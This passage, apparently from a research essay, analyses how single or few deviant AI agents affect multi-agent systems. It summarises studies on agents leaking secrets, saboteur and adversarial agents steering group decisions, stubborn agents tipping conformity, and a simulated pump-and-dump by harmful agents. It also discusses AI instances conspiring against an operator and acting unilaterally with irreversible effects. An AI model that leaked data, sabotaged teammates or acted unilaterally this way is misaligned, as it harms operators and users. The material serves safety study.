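Discussion among agents can also weaken the influence of their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents exercises that psychologists use with human groups. In one, a team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by their value for survival. One agent received the reasoning behind NASA's official ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' error was 79% greater than the informed agent's. Telling the other agents who the expert was did not help, as the teams' error was then 82% greater than the expert's.

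The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and everyone else's. Teams that did this more performed worse. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit was of little use on the sunlit side of the Moon, and another agent then suggested moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. When Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, the larger teams fell further behind their expert and came closer to the average of their members.

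Teams of stronger models did better on standard tests. They were about as good as their best member overall, but they missed many answers that one of their members knew. Pappu and colleagues report that the teams fell 6% to 41% short of an ideal team that would find the right answer whenever any member had it. On four of the five tests, the teams came within two percentage points of the best single model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, the team scored 28%, the best single model 29% and the ideal team 47.5%. Each test used only 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

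The same tendency can protect a team from a saboteur. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the others, the results got only slightly worse. They suggest that discussion dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. A team that decides by majority would probably have resisted a lone saboteur even without this effect. The protection covers only what the team decides together. If the saboteur had held a password, the other members' influence on the ranking would not have stopped it from sending the password to someone outside.

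### The lowest score and the mean in human teams

Human groups usually do better than their average member too, but seldom better than their best. For *The Task Space*, researchers had 1,231 people work on 20 tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six. Groups did better than a randomly chosen individual in 19 of the tasks, but better than the best of an equal number of individuals in only five. Group results often differed greatly between tasks that seemed similar, so a task's type is only a rough guide to how well a group will do.

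In *Relating member ability and personality to work-team processes and team effectiveness*, Barrick, Stewart and colleagues (1998) studied 51 work teams with 652 employees to find which member matters most. For each trait, they calculated the team's mean, lowest score, highest score and spread. The lowest score should predict performance best if a team's work is purely conjunctive, and the mean should predict it best if the work is compensatory.

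Whether a team's lowest or mean score better predicts its performance depends on the trait and the setting, according to *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance* (2007), which pools the results of many studies. In workplaces, the lowest score for agreeableness and the mean scores for conscientiousness and openness to experience strongly predicted performance. This may be because one quarrelsome colleague can disrupt everyone's work, whereas hard-working colleagues can make up for a lazy one. In laboratory studies, both the lowest and the highest scores for mental ability were related to performance. A later review, *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness* (Qu, 2024), found that cognitive ability predicted performance whether one used the mean, the lowest or the highest score.

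The weakest member's effect can also depend on who leads. *Effects of Individual Differences on the Performance of Hierarchical Decision-Making Teams* reports on 51 teams, each with a leader and three staff. The researchers scored each team's staff by their weakest member. Decisions were most accurate when both the leader and the weakest staff member were able and conscientious.

These studies measure how well people work together, not whether one of them causes a disaster. Small teams also make it hard to separate the effect of the lowest score from that of the mean. In teams of four drawn at random from a population with normally distributed scores, the correlation between the mean and the lowest score is about 0.71, so either one will often seem to predict well because it is correlated with the other. With 1,000 members, the correlation falls to about 0.09, and differences in the mean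 account for less than 1% of the variation in the lowest score.

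## Leaks and irreversible actions: outcomes one member can cause

One instance can leak a secret or delete a database without the others contributing to the result. By contrast, when a slow member delays a shared task, the whole group is still doing the work. One instance can cause such harm alone only under certain conditions, and an operator who knows them can often remove one.

### What makes one member sufficient

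A single member can cause a harm alone if it has the means and needs nobody else's consent, and if nobody can reverse or contain the result in time. When all members meet these conditions, the harm is a worst-member outcome for the whole population.

Each condition corresponds to a number in the formulas for series and k-out-of-n systems. Giving fewer instances the means to cause the harm lowers $n$, the number of members that can cause it. Requiring a second member's consent raises $k$ from 1 to 2. Making results reversible lowers the effective $p$, because a deviation then does harm only if nobody undoes it in time.

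A password meets the last condition only partly, because the operator can change it. Suppose again that 1,000 instances hold a password and that each leaks it with probability 0.001 a day. If the operator notices nine leaks in ten and changes the password before anyone uses it, the daily chance of a harmful leak falls from 63% to 9.5%. Without this monitoring, the same reduction would require a model that leaks a tenth as often. Changing the password after a thief has used it prevents further access but does not recover data the thief has already copied.

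A deleted database can be recovered if there is a usable backup. If each of the 1,000 instances deletes the database with probability 0.001, and the backup is unusable 1% of the time, the chance of losing the data permanently is about 0.6%. Each minimal cut set now has two components, an instance and the backup. However, if the permission that lets an instance delete the database also lets it delete the backup, a single instance can again cause permanent data loss.

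Nobody can take back a published secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of the hydrogen bomb. They write that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. For a harm like this, the population consists of everyone able to cause it, including people the others have never heard of.

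### How long a large group can keep a secret

The physicist David Robert Grimes used the same reasoning to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. The model in Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that a leak by any conspirator exposes the whole plot, that leaks are independent, and that every conspirator has the same small probability $p$ of leaking in a given year. If $N$ people are in on the secret, the probability that it comes out within $t$ years is

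$$L = 1 - e^{-t\varphi}, \qquad \varphi = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

To estimate $p$, Grimes took three real scandals and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis until Peter Buxtun exposed them in 1972. In the third, Frederic Whitehurst revealed in 1998 that many of the FBI's forensic tests were unsound.

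| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated $p$ per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million per person per year, to give the conspirators the best chance. At that rate, a plot can include only about 1,250 people if its risk of exposure over ten years is to stay at or below 5%. A Moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years.

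The formula is wrong for very large groups, as a direct calculation shows. With a million conspirators, the chance that at least one leaks within a year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00000409)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.98,$$

but Grimes's formula gives 0.63. The exponential needs the expected number of leaks per year, which is $Np$, or 4.09 in this case. The formula uses $\varphi$ instead, which is the probability of at least one leak in a year and so can never exceed 1. As a result, it never gives more than 63% for the first year, no matter how many people know the secret.

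For a few thousand people, $\varphi$ and $Np$ are almost equal, so the error is negligible. For larger groups the error understates the chance of a leak, so Grimes's conclusion stands. Direct counting gives the Moon-landing hoax a 95% chance of exposure within 1.8 years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same formula for $\varphi$ but measured time in weeks. This almost removes the error, because the chance of a leak in any one week is small even for a million people. For a group of that size, it gives about a 98% chance of a leak within a year.

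The published correction deals with a different mistake. Grimes had also modelled plots whose members gradually die, and in some of these the probability of exposure rose for some decades and then fell. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that this is impossible, since an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced $t\varphi$ with the integral of $\varphi$ over time, so that the probability rises throughout. The correction kept the same definition of $\varphi$. The main results also stayed the same, because they concern groups of constant size.

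In the same online discussion, Martin Robbins objected that three cases are too few to estimate $p$, especially when one result is more than 50 times the others. The economist Richard Tol added that the mathematics was textbook material. Chris Bauch, who edited the paper for the journal, replied that nobody had applied it to conspiracies before and that Grimes had used the lowest of the three estimates.

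Robbins's objection matters most for anyone who wants to use the number, because replacing the NSA figure with the FBI one shrinks the largest group that could keep a secret for ten years with a 5% risk of exposure from about 1,250 people to 21. Grimes acknowledges that $p$ may be too high, because all three secrets came out and plots that are still hidden could not enter the estimate. But Grimes also counted the NSA's entire staff as conspirators, although most of them probably knew nothing about the programme, which makes $p$ too low.

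The four-in-a-million estimate is for people, who risked their careers and sometimes their freedom by talking. The same way of counting applies to AI agents, but their leak rates have to be measured.

### Secrets among AI agents

In the experiments published so far, AI agents leak far more often than Grimes's conspirators. In *PRISM*, a paper on a defence against leaks that is unrelated to the NSA programme of the same name, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had four agents work one after another on 2,000 software tasks. The agents could read files containing 40 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and each saw everything earlier agents had written. Without any defence, the agents leaked at least one secret in 71.2% of the tasks. The rate was about the same whether the request was harmless or openly asked for secrets.

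That figure should not be used to predict what happens in real deployments, because Tapwal and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke leaks and all four models were small, with at most nine billion weights. The experiment does show that an agent may pass on a password simply because the password is in the text the agent is working from.

Whether such a leak does harm depends on where the secret goes. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave agents private records and counted a leak whenever information the task did not require appeared in a message, shared memory or the final answer. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Teams leaked in 27.2% of final answers, compared with 43.2% for agents working alone, but 68.8% of runs leaked in messages between agents. In one case, a scheduling agent passed a patient's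 complete medical record to another agent, then sent the user an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing.

If an agent has sent a record only to another agent in the same system, the record is still contained and the operator may be able to delete it, but one more agent can now leak it outside. In the runs reported by El Yagoubi and colleagues, about 60% of those that leaked did so only internally, so an operator who checked only final answers would miss them. The paper says such checks miss 41.7% of violations, but 41.7% is the share of all runs, including those with no leak, that leaked only internally.

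Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios with teams of two, four, seven and ten agents. Information leaked in 60.6% to 62.8% of the scenarios, whatever the team's size or structure. If each agent had added an independent risk of a leak, a rate of 61% with two agents would imply 99% with ten.

This is probably because the new agents did not bring independent risks. They did not hold the secret from the start, and all the teams faced the same tasks, some of which presumably make a leak more likely whichever agents work on them. Adding agents did change who received the secret. In teams where every agent could write to every other, it reached one of the added agents in about 45% of scenarios, with little difference between four, seven and ten agents. In a hierarchy of seven, this happened in about 50%. In the series formula, $n$ should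 therefore be the number of separate opportunities to leak, which may be much smaller than the number of agents.

Longer conversations also add less risk than they would if the risk at each turn were independent. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 4,410 dialogues in which an agent knew many personal details about its user and had to share only those the task called for. Going from one turn to six raised the leak rate up to threefold, whereas six equal and independent small risks would have raised it almost sixfold. Models that shared more of the necessary details also tended to leak more of the private ones, so an operator could not get a discreet agent just by choosing the most capable one.

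In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed an agent that tried to extract private details into groups of four to six agents, and found a similar levelling off. Most of the leaked details came out in the first few of ten rounds. Groups in which every agent could talk to every other agent leaked more than groups arranged in a chain or a tree.

Agents may also become more likely to leak private information when others do. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated a social network modelled on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and reply to each other. They gave each of 2,533 agents an invented person's profile with about 97 personal details, and ran the network for 25 simulated days. About 2,500 of the roughly 111,000 posts and replies revealed private information, an average of about one per agent. A reply leaked 12.8% of the time if the one before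 it had leaked, and 1.6% of the time if it had not.

Part of this difference may reflect the topic. More than 16% of posts in an introductions forum contained leaks, compared with under 2% in some technical forums, and replies in the same thread share a topic. The comparison therefore does not prove that one agent's leak caused the next. A model detected the leaks, and Priyanshu and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound.

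Even if leaks are contagious, that does not affect whether a first leak happens. Tapwal and colleagues calculate the risk for a group with the formula for a series system, and suggest that contagion makes this an underestimate. But before the first leak there is nothing to imitate. In a thread of 50 replies with the rates that Priyanshu and colleagues found, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - 0.016)^{50} \approx 0.55.$$

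The overall rate of 1.8% would give 60%, which is too high because that rate includes leaks that followed other leaks. If a single leak destroys a secret, contagion makes no difference after the first leak. Contagion matters when each agent guards a different person's data, because more people are harmed, or when an outsider has to collect several pieces of information.

Telling agents not to reveal private information reduces leaks, but not enough to prevent an outcome that a single agent can cause. In a separate test, Priyanshu and colleagues placed single agents in a copy of the network, usually with added posts that made sharing private details look normal. With an explicit instruction not to reveal private information, GPT-5's leaking posts fell from 2,296 to 482, while those of the older GPT-4o fell only from 2,624 to 2,102.

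### The unilateralist's curse

Leaks are often careless, but a member can also cause harm after thinking carefully and meaning well. Suppose several agents could each release a new organism into the wild, and all of them want to do so only if it benefits everyone. Their estimates of the benefit will differ, so if each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic agent decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. The landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

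In the mathematical model, an action has a true value $V$, which no agent knows. Each of $n$ agents makes an estimate equal to $V$ plus an error of its own. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent acts if its estimate is positive. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the probability that somebody acts is

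$$P = 1 - \Phi(-V)^n.$$

When an action is clearly harmful, with $V = -1$, a single agent wrongly judges it to be beneficial about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is 50% with four agents, 58% with five, and 97% with 20. The group is biased towards action because any one agent can act alone, even though none of the agents is selfish or individually biased towards action.

Bostrom and colleagues call the curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem about majority votes. Each of the five agents judges the harmful action correctly 84% of the time, so a majority would approve it only 3% of the time. If any one agent can act alone, the action happens 58% of the time. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the truth while the highest estimate moves further above it. With five agents, the average is typically within about half a unit of −1, but the highest is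 positive more often than not.

An agent that knows about the curse can correct for it without consulting anyone. Its decision matters only if no other agent acts, since otherwise the action happens anyway. It should therefore estimate the action's value assuming that all the others have judged it not worth taking. Their judgment would be evidence against the action, and stronger evidence the more of them there are. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, because whoever wins has probably overestimated the item's value. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate.

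Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for acting in an example where the true values of possible actions are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate of an action's value. With two agents, each should act only on estimates above 0.54, and with four, only on estimates above 1. By the same calculation, the threshold for 1,000 agents is about 3.2. The table shows the effect on a harmful action ($V = -1$) and a beneficial one ($V = +1$).

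| Agents able to act | Harmful action taken, acting on any positive estimate | Harmful action taken, using the best threshold | Beneficial action taken, using the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 12% | 90% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 94% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | about 1% | almost 100% |

With the right threshold for acting, larger groups are less likely both to take a bad action and to miss a good one. An extremely high estimate among 1,000 independent ones is good evidence that the action is worthwhile, but a slightly positive one is almost no evidence.

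This solution requires each agent to know how many others could act, how large their errors are, and that they all use the same threshold. An AI agent often cannot tell how many other instances face the same choice unless an operator informs it. The errors also have to be independent. Copies of one model may all overestimate the value of the same action. An agent can then learn much less from whether the others hold back, because they may all act. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do these calculations in practice. They also discuss sharing information before deciding, and leaving the decision to the group or to one designated member.

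The curse works in reverse when any member can block an action. If a beneficial action with $V = +1$ needs the agreement of all five agents, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 58%. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and point to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect a mistake about what is good for everyone. A rule that lets any instance stop an irreversible action therefore prevents more harmful actions but also blocks more beneficial ones.

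The curse is milder when someone can undo the action. The group spends effort reversing it and suffers whatever damage occurs before anyone notices. Agents that disagree may also keep undoing one another's work, for example if one instance deletes a file it considers dangerous and another restores it.

### Does acting alone do more harm than good?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument as true but doubts that it matters in most everyday situations. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch them. This holds even though other researchers might have dropped the drug, which seems to be a reason for caution under the curse. In the terms used here, the researcher's decision is not sufficient to cause harm, since others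 still have to consent.

According to Armstrong, the curse matters where society has not built such safeguards, namely for rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. The argument then applies to fewer cases but is no weaker, because in those cases one member is enough to cause the outcome.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader objection. It argues that a general principle of deferring to others would mostly slow progress, because conformity, loyalty and the fear of punishment already hold people back. Its examples of people who did good by acting against the prevailing view include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology,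 but argues that the dangers there are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals play only a small part in them.

Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this in discussing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have benefited humanity overall, if people were otherwise too reluctant to act alone. They also suspect that history remembers the successes of lone actors better than their failures.

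The historical examples are therefore consistent with the model. They concern the total amount of unilateral action, which depends on several pressures, and the model describes the effect of only one. Judging whether that total was too high or too low would require a count of failures as well as a list of famous successes. The question is more open for AI agents than for people, because an instance does not risk prison or its career. The pressures that the post relies on are therefore largely absent, and any restraint has to come from training or from limits on what the instance can do.

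A comment under the post points out that the curse arises among agents who all want the common good, an assumption that matters more for Ellsberg's case. Many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence that publication would do harm. The advice to be more cautious when others hold back therefore depends on why they hold back. In response to the historical argument, another commenter says that technology increasingly has irreversible global effects, so past experience may be a poor guide.

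### One honest member among many

A single member can also protect people. The NSA's surveillance, the Tuskegee study and the FBI's forensic methods each became public largely because one insider spoke out. If many AI agents conspired against their operator, one honest instance might be enough to reveal the plot. If each of 1,000 conspiring instances had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be over 99.99%.

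This protection works only if the honest member knows about the plot, has a way to report it and reaches someone who will act. Grimes assumes that one leak is always enough, but the scandals used to estimate $p$ suggest otherwise. Whitehurst's superiors ignored the hundreds of letters he wrote to them between 1992 and 1997. In the Tuskegee case, people had raised ethical questions in the mid-1960s, several years before Buxtun's disclosure ended the secrecy. A report that superiors are free to ignore needs their consent to take effect, so one member cannot cause the outcome alone.

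Copies of one model might not decide independently whether to report a plot. If all of them are willing or all are unwilling, 1,000 copies protect the operator little better than one. Conspirators could also keep the group small or leave out any instance that seemed likely to talk. Grimes suspects that plots stay secret more because they have few members than because those members are unusually loyal.

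False reports add up just as true ones do. If each of 1,000 honest instances wrongly reports a conspiracy once in 1,000 days, the operator will receive at least one false report on 63% of days. A real report could easily be overlooked among them, and a false one can do harm if it goes straight to the authorities, as with the invented tip about the Philadelphia homicide. An operator can limit this harm by having instances report to people who investigate before anyone acts. But if the operator is the one doing wrong, an instance that can report only to the operator is in the same position as Whitehurst was with his letters.

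## Outcomes that turn when deviant members pass a threshold

A leaked password does harm whatever the other members do, but a deviant member often does most of its harm by changing how the others behave. An agent that spreads a false rumour about a company can hardly move the share price unless enough other agents believe the rumour, repeat it and trade on it. One such agent might have no effect, while ten might start a rush of trading. The number needed depends on how members influence one another, so testing each member alone does not reveal it.

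### How following the majority creates a tipping point

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in nine language models. They formed groups of 50 copies of one model and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, one randomly selected agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which of the two to support. The agents exchanged no arguments and had no memory.

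If $N_A$ of the $N$ agents hold the first opinion and $N_B$ the second, the group's lean is $m = (N_A - N_B)/N$, which runs from −1 to 1. For almost all models and topics, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{1 + \tanh[\beta(m + h)]\right\}.$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ measures the model's own bias towards the first opinion. When $\beta$ is greater than 1 and the bias is small, the group can stay with either opinion for a very long time. An agent that switches sides still sees a large majority for the old opinion, so it will probably switch back at its next turn. A group can therefore get stuck on an opinion that it would have rejected if it had started evenly split.

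De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. In one experiment with Google's Gemma 3 27B, a group of 50 ordinary agents settled on "gender self-identification" when no stubborn agents were present. When 35 stubborn agents supporting "biological sex classification" joined, the group switched to that opinion and kept it after they left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents could not permanently change the same model's opinion, and the group returned to supporting renewable energy after they left.

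The difference comes from the model's bias. The table applies the equations of De Marzo and colleagues to a large group with $\beta = 2$ that starts with the opinion its members favour.

| Bias towards the original opinion | Stubborn agents needed per 100 ordinary ones | After they leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | The group stays switched |
| 0.1 | 28 | The group stays switched |
| 0.2 | 40 | The group stays switched |
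| 0.3 | 54 | The group switches back |

A stronger bias makes the group harder to tip, and a bias above about 0.27 also makes the change temporary. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs had a bias small enough for a lasting switch. The share was about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. In some cases, fewer than 10 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones were enough to tip the group.

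If a lasting switch is possible, an operator cannot reverse it just by removing the stubborn agents, because the remaining members now keep one another in the wrong state. The operator also has to correct what those members see. Agents react to the opinions shown to them, so a small minority that posts often enough can have the effect of a larger one.

### Enlarging the population

In these equations the tipping point is a fixed share of the population, so a group ten times as large needs ten times as many stubborn agents to tip. For the shared password, one deviant member is enough at any group size. This suggests that we can tell the kinds of outcome apart by enlarging the population and checking how many deviant members it takes to produce the bad outcome.

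Let $K_c(N)$ be the number of deviant members at which a population of $N$ has a 50% chance of the bad outcome. One measures it at several sizes and fits

$$K_c(N) \propto N^s.$$

| Exponent $s$ | As the population grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number needed stays constant | The shared password |
| Between 0 and 1 | The number rises but the share falls | A rumour that spreads further in a larger group |
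| 1 | The share needed stays constant | A majority vote |

If one deviant member is enough to change the outcome however large the population grows, it is a worst-member outcome. If the number needed stays at three, as with the password in pieces, it is strictly a threshold outcome, but it becomes more like a worst-member outcome as the population grows. If the number needed is a constant share of the population, as in the k-out-of-n examples, growth makes it harder to reach by chance, as long as that share is above the failure rate. If the number needed grows more slowly than the population, a failure rate that is safe in a small population can be too high in a large one.

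The test requires groups of several sizes, because a threshold of three deviant members in a group of five could be a fixed number or a fixed share of 60%. Everything else must also stay the same, including how many contacts each member has, but members may behave differently in a larger group. De Marzo and colleagues found that as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the pull of the majority stayed the same or rose slightly while the models' own bias shrank. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses an earlier result in which the majority's pull becomes too weak for agreement once a group is large enough, and links this to how well a model can judge shares in a long list. A tipping point measured in a group of 50 may therefore be wrong for a group of 50,000. However, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that the behavior of simulated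 groups stops changing beyond a certain size, in which case an operator would not need to test the full population.

### A simulated market of up to 2,000 agents

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a simulated financial market. Agents exchange messages over a social network and trade for 30 days. Ordinary agents have limited attention, trust some senders more than others and follow one of five trading styles. In the main scenario, the harmful agents run a "pump and dump", in which they buy a little-traded asset, promote it and sell once others have bought. The market counts as collapsed if, on any one day, harmful messages have spread widely and either the price is badly distorted or trading has become very difficult.

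The researchers varied the share of harmful agents at six population sizes, with 12 runs for each setting. Collapse was rare at low shares, then became common over a narrow range of higher shares.

| Agents | Share of harmful agents for a 50% chance of collapse | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 5 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
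| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

The number of harmful agents needed to make collapse as likely as not grows roughly as $N^{0.78}$, more slowly than the population $N$. If 3% of agents are harmful, a society of 100 contains three of them and will usually survive, while a society of 2,000 contains 60, well above the 44 needed for even odds of collapse. The share needed for even odds falls slowly, however. At this exponent, it halves when the population becomes about 23 times as large.

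The exponent is less certain than it appears in the table. For the two largest societies, the 50% point is the highest share that Zhang and colleagues tested, so one fewer collapse among the 12 runs would have left that point unknown. In a smaller check with six runs per setting, societies of 2,000 did not reach a 50% collapse rate at any share tested. Without the largest size, the exponent rises to about 0.82. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.85, which excludes both a constant number and a constant share.

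A separate experiment kept the number of harmful agents fixed while the society grew. As long as the market did not collapse, doubling the population cut the severity of the disruption by about 46%. The reduction was still 41% to 43% under three different rules for how much trading the market could absorb, which suggests that it did not come only from larger markets having more money to absorb the harmful trades. Extra members dilute this kind of harm, unlike the harm from a leaked password.

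Zhang and colleagues also found that doubling the average number of contacts lowered the share of deviant agents needed for collapse by 1.7 percentage points, roughly halving it. Making agents follow social information more strongly clearly changed individual decisions but had almost no effect on that share. When harmful messages could travel only one step from their senders, the chance of collapse never reached 50% in the range tested. Hiding the market disturbance from agents made little difference. In this market, the danger depends mostly on how far messages travel, and an operator could reduce it by limiting how many agents can pass a message on.

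That conclusion may not apply to other kinds of manipulation. In a scenario where influential accounts promoted an asset while secretly selling it, collapse became likely when between 0.3% and 1% of agents were harmful, or one to three agents in a society of 300. In another, where harmful agents placed fake orders and canceled them before anyone could accept them, collapse became likely at 10% to 15%. A fourth scenario, in which harmful agents traded with themselves to fake demand, never collapsed, even when they made up 12% of the population. Its severity score peaked at 0.083, and a score of 1 counts as collapse. The scenarios define collapse differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

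The biggest limitation is that most of the agents followed fixed rules written by the researchers and were not language models. Language models controlled at most five agents in a society of 100 and ten in a society of 2,000, and they only adjusted a few settings every five days. Societies without any language models behaved similarly. Zhang and colleagues tried five other language models and again found that the share fell as societies grew larger. But because the models affected so few agents, these runs are closer to repeats of the same simulation than to tests of different AI systems.

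The result therefore depends largely on the written rules, and other rules can give a very different one. Zhang and colleagues simulated a standard model in which members join in once enough of their neighbours have. They report tipping points of only 1.5 to 4 harmful agents. Each is exactly half the smallest number tested, as it would be if even the smallest group had caused a collapse every time. The true tipping points could be even lower, which would make the outcome close to a worst-member one.

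### Five advisers and one decision

A threshold can also arise when a single agent decides after hearing from others. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* by Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), one agent answered questions after reading the answers and reasons of five peers. Between zero and five of the peers were adversaries instructed to argue for the same wrong answer. In the main experiment, all six agents were copies of one model.

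The table shows how often the deciding agent correctly answered questions about gender stereotypes. The answer is in the text for questions with clear evidence, while the right answer to those with unclear evidence is that nobody can tell.

| Adversaries among five peers | GPT-4o, unclear evidence | GPT-4o, clear evidence | Qwen2.5 14B, clear evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 93% | 83% |
| 1 | 98% | 93% | 81% |
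| 2 | 96% | 91% | 65% |
| 3 | 83% | 66% | 40% |
| 4 | 38% | 50% | 27% |
| 5 | 17% | 39% | 20% |

Ko and colleagues conclude that most models withstood one or two adversaries, and that accuracy collapsed once three of the five peers were adversarial. GPT-4o's results fit this pattern well when the evidence was clear. With unclear evidence, its accuracy dropped most when the fourth adversary was added, and Qwen2.5 14B was already much less accurate with two. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, also fell sharply on questions about race with unclear evidence, from 99% with two adversaries to 67% with three.

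When the evidence was clear, GPT-4o was still right half the time against four adversaries, so the deciding agent did not simply count votes. It was also sometimes wrong when most of its peers were right. Condorcet's theorem gives little assurance here because it assumes that voters err independently, while these adversaries coordinate on one error, and because the deciding agent can ignore the majority.

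One adversary was enough to do harm under several conditions:

- **A weaker deciding agent.** With clear evidence, the accuracy of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B fell from 82% to 77% as soon as one peer was adversarial.
- **A more capable adversary.** When Qwen2.5 7B had to choose the right software tool, it was right 74% of the time against an adversarial copy of itself and 68% against one based on the 14B model.
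- **A longer argument.** When a single adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten percentage points on questions with clear evidence.

A loss of five points may be tolerable when only the average score matters, but if each wrong answer triggers a payment or deletes a file, the same adversary causes about 50 more harmful actions per 1,000 decisions. The deciding agent is also a single point of failure, because five honest peers cannot stop it from giving a wrong answer. Ko and colleagues always used five peers, so their experiment does not show whether the threshold in a group of 50 would be three adversaries or 30.

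### Well-placed members

In a network, some members have far more contacts than others, and how many contacts the deviant members have can matter more than how many deviant members there are. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied this with a game in which two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. The researchers recorded how likely four language models were to choose each word in every possible situation, and used those probabilities to simulate up to 100,000 agents.

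Once a population of 10,000 agents had settled on one word, researchers replaced some of them with committed agents that always used the other word. In the most uneven network, the median share needed to overturn the convention was about 3% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. About 260 well-connected agents could therefore be as effective as 1,600 randomly placed ones. For most of the models, the convention was harder to overturn when every agent could meet every other than when a network limited their contacts, so a test without a realistic network can make a system look safer than it is.

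The results also varied greatly with the model and the pair of words. With a Llama model, 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn some conventions. In 27 other settings, committed agents had to make up at least 95% of the population. The same game can therefore produce anything from a near worst-member outcome to one that even a large majority cannot change.

A member can also have unusual influence because of its status. When Huang and colleagues presented one agent as an authority, later agents followed its position even when this meant abandoning a plan that met the required standards. Some models also respond more than others to a single dissenter. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), 16 of 20 agents privately opposed a policy, but most of them supported it in public. After one agent openly voiced doubts, a large rise in opposition followed in 48% of scenarios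 with GPT-4o, but in 0% to 26% with seven other models. The prompts described the agents as wanting to fit in, which probably made all the groups harder to sway.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) seems to contradict Passaro and colleagues. Dhayalkar measured how eight small language models change their confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, then simulated 10,000 agents with the fitted rules. The shape of the network explained almost none of the variation in the agents' final average confidence. Making 10% of agents stubborn moved that average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it often prevented agreement. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 100% to zero.

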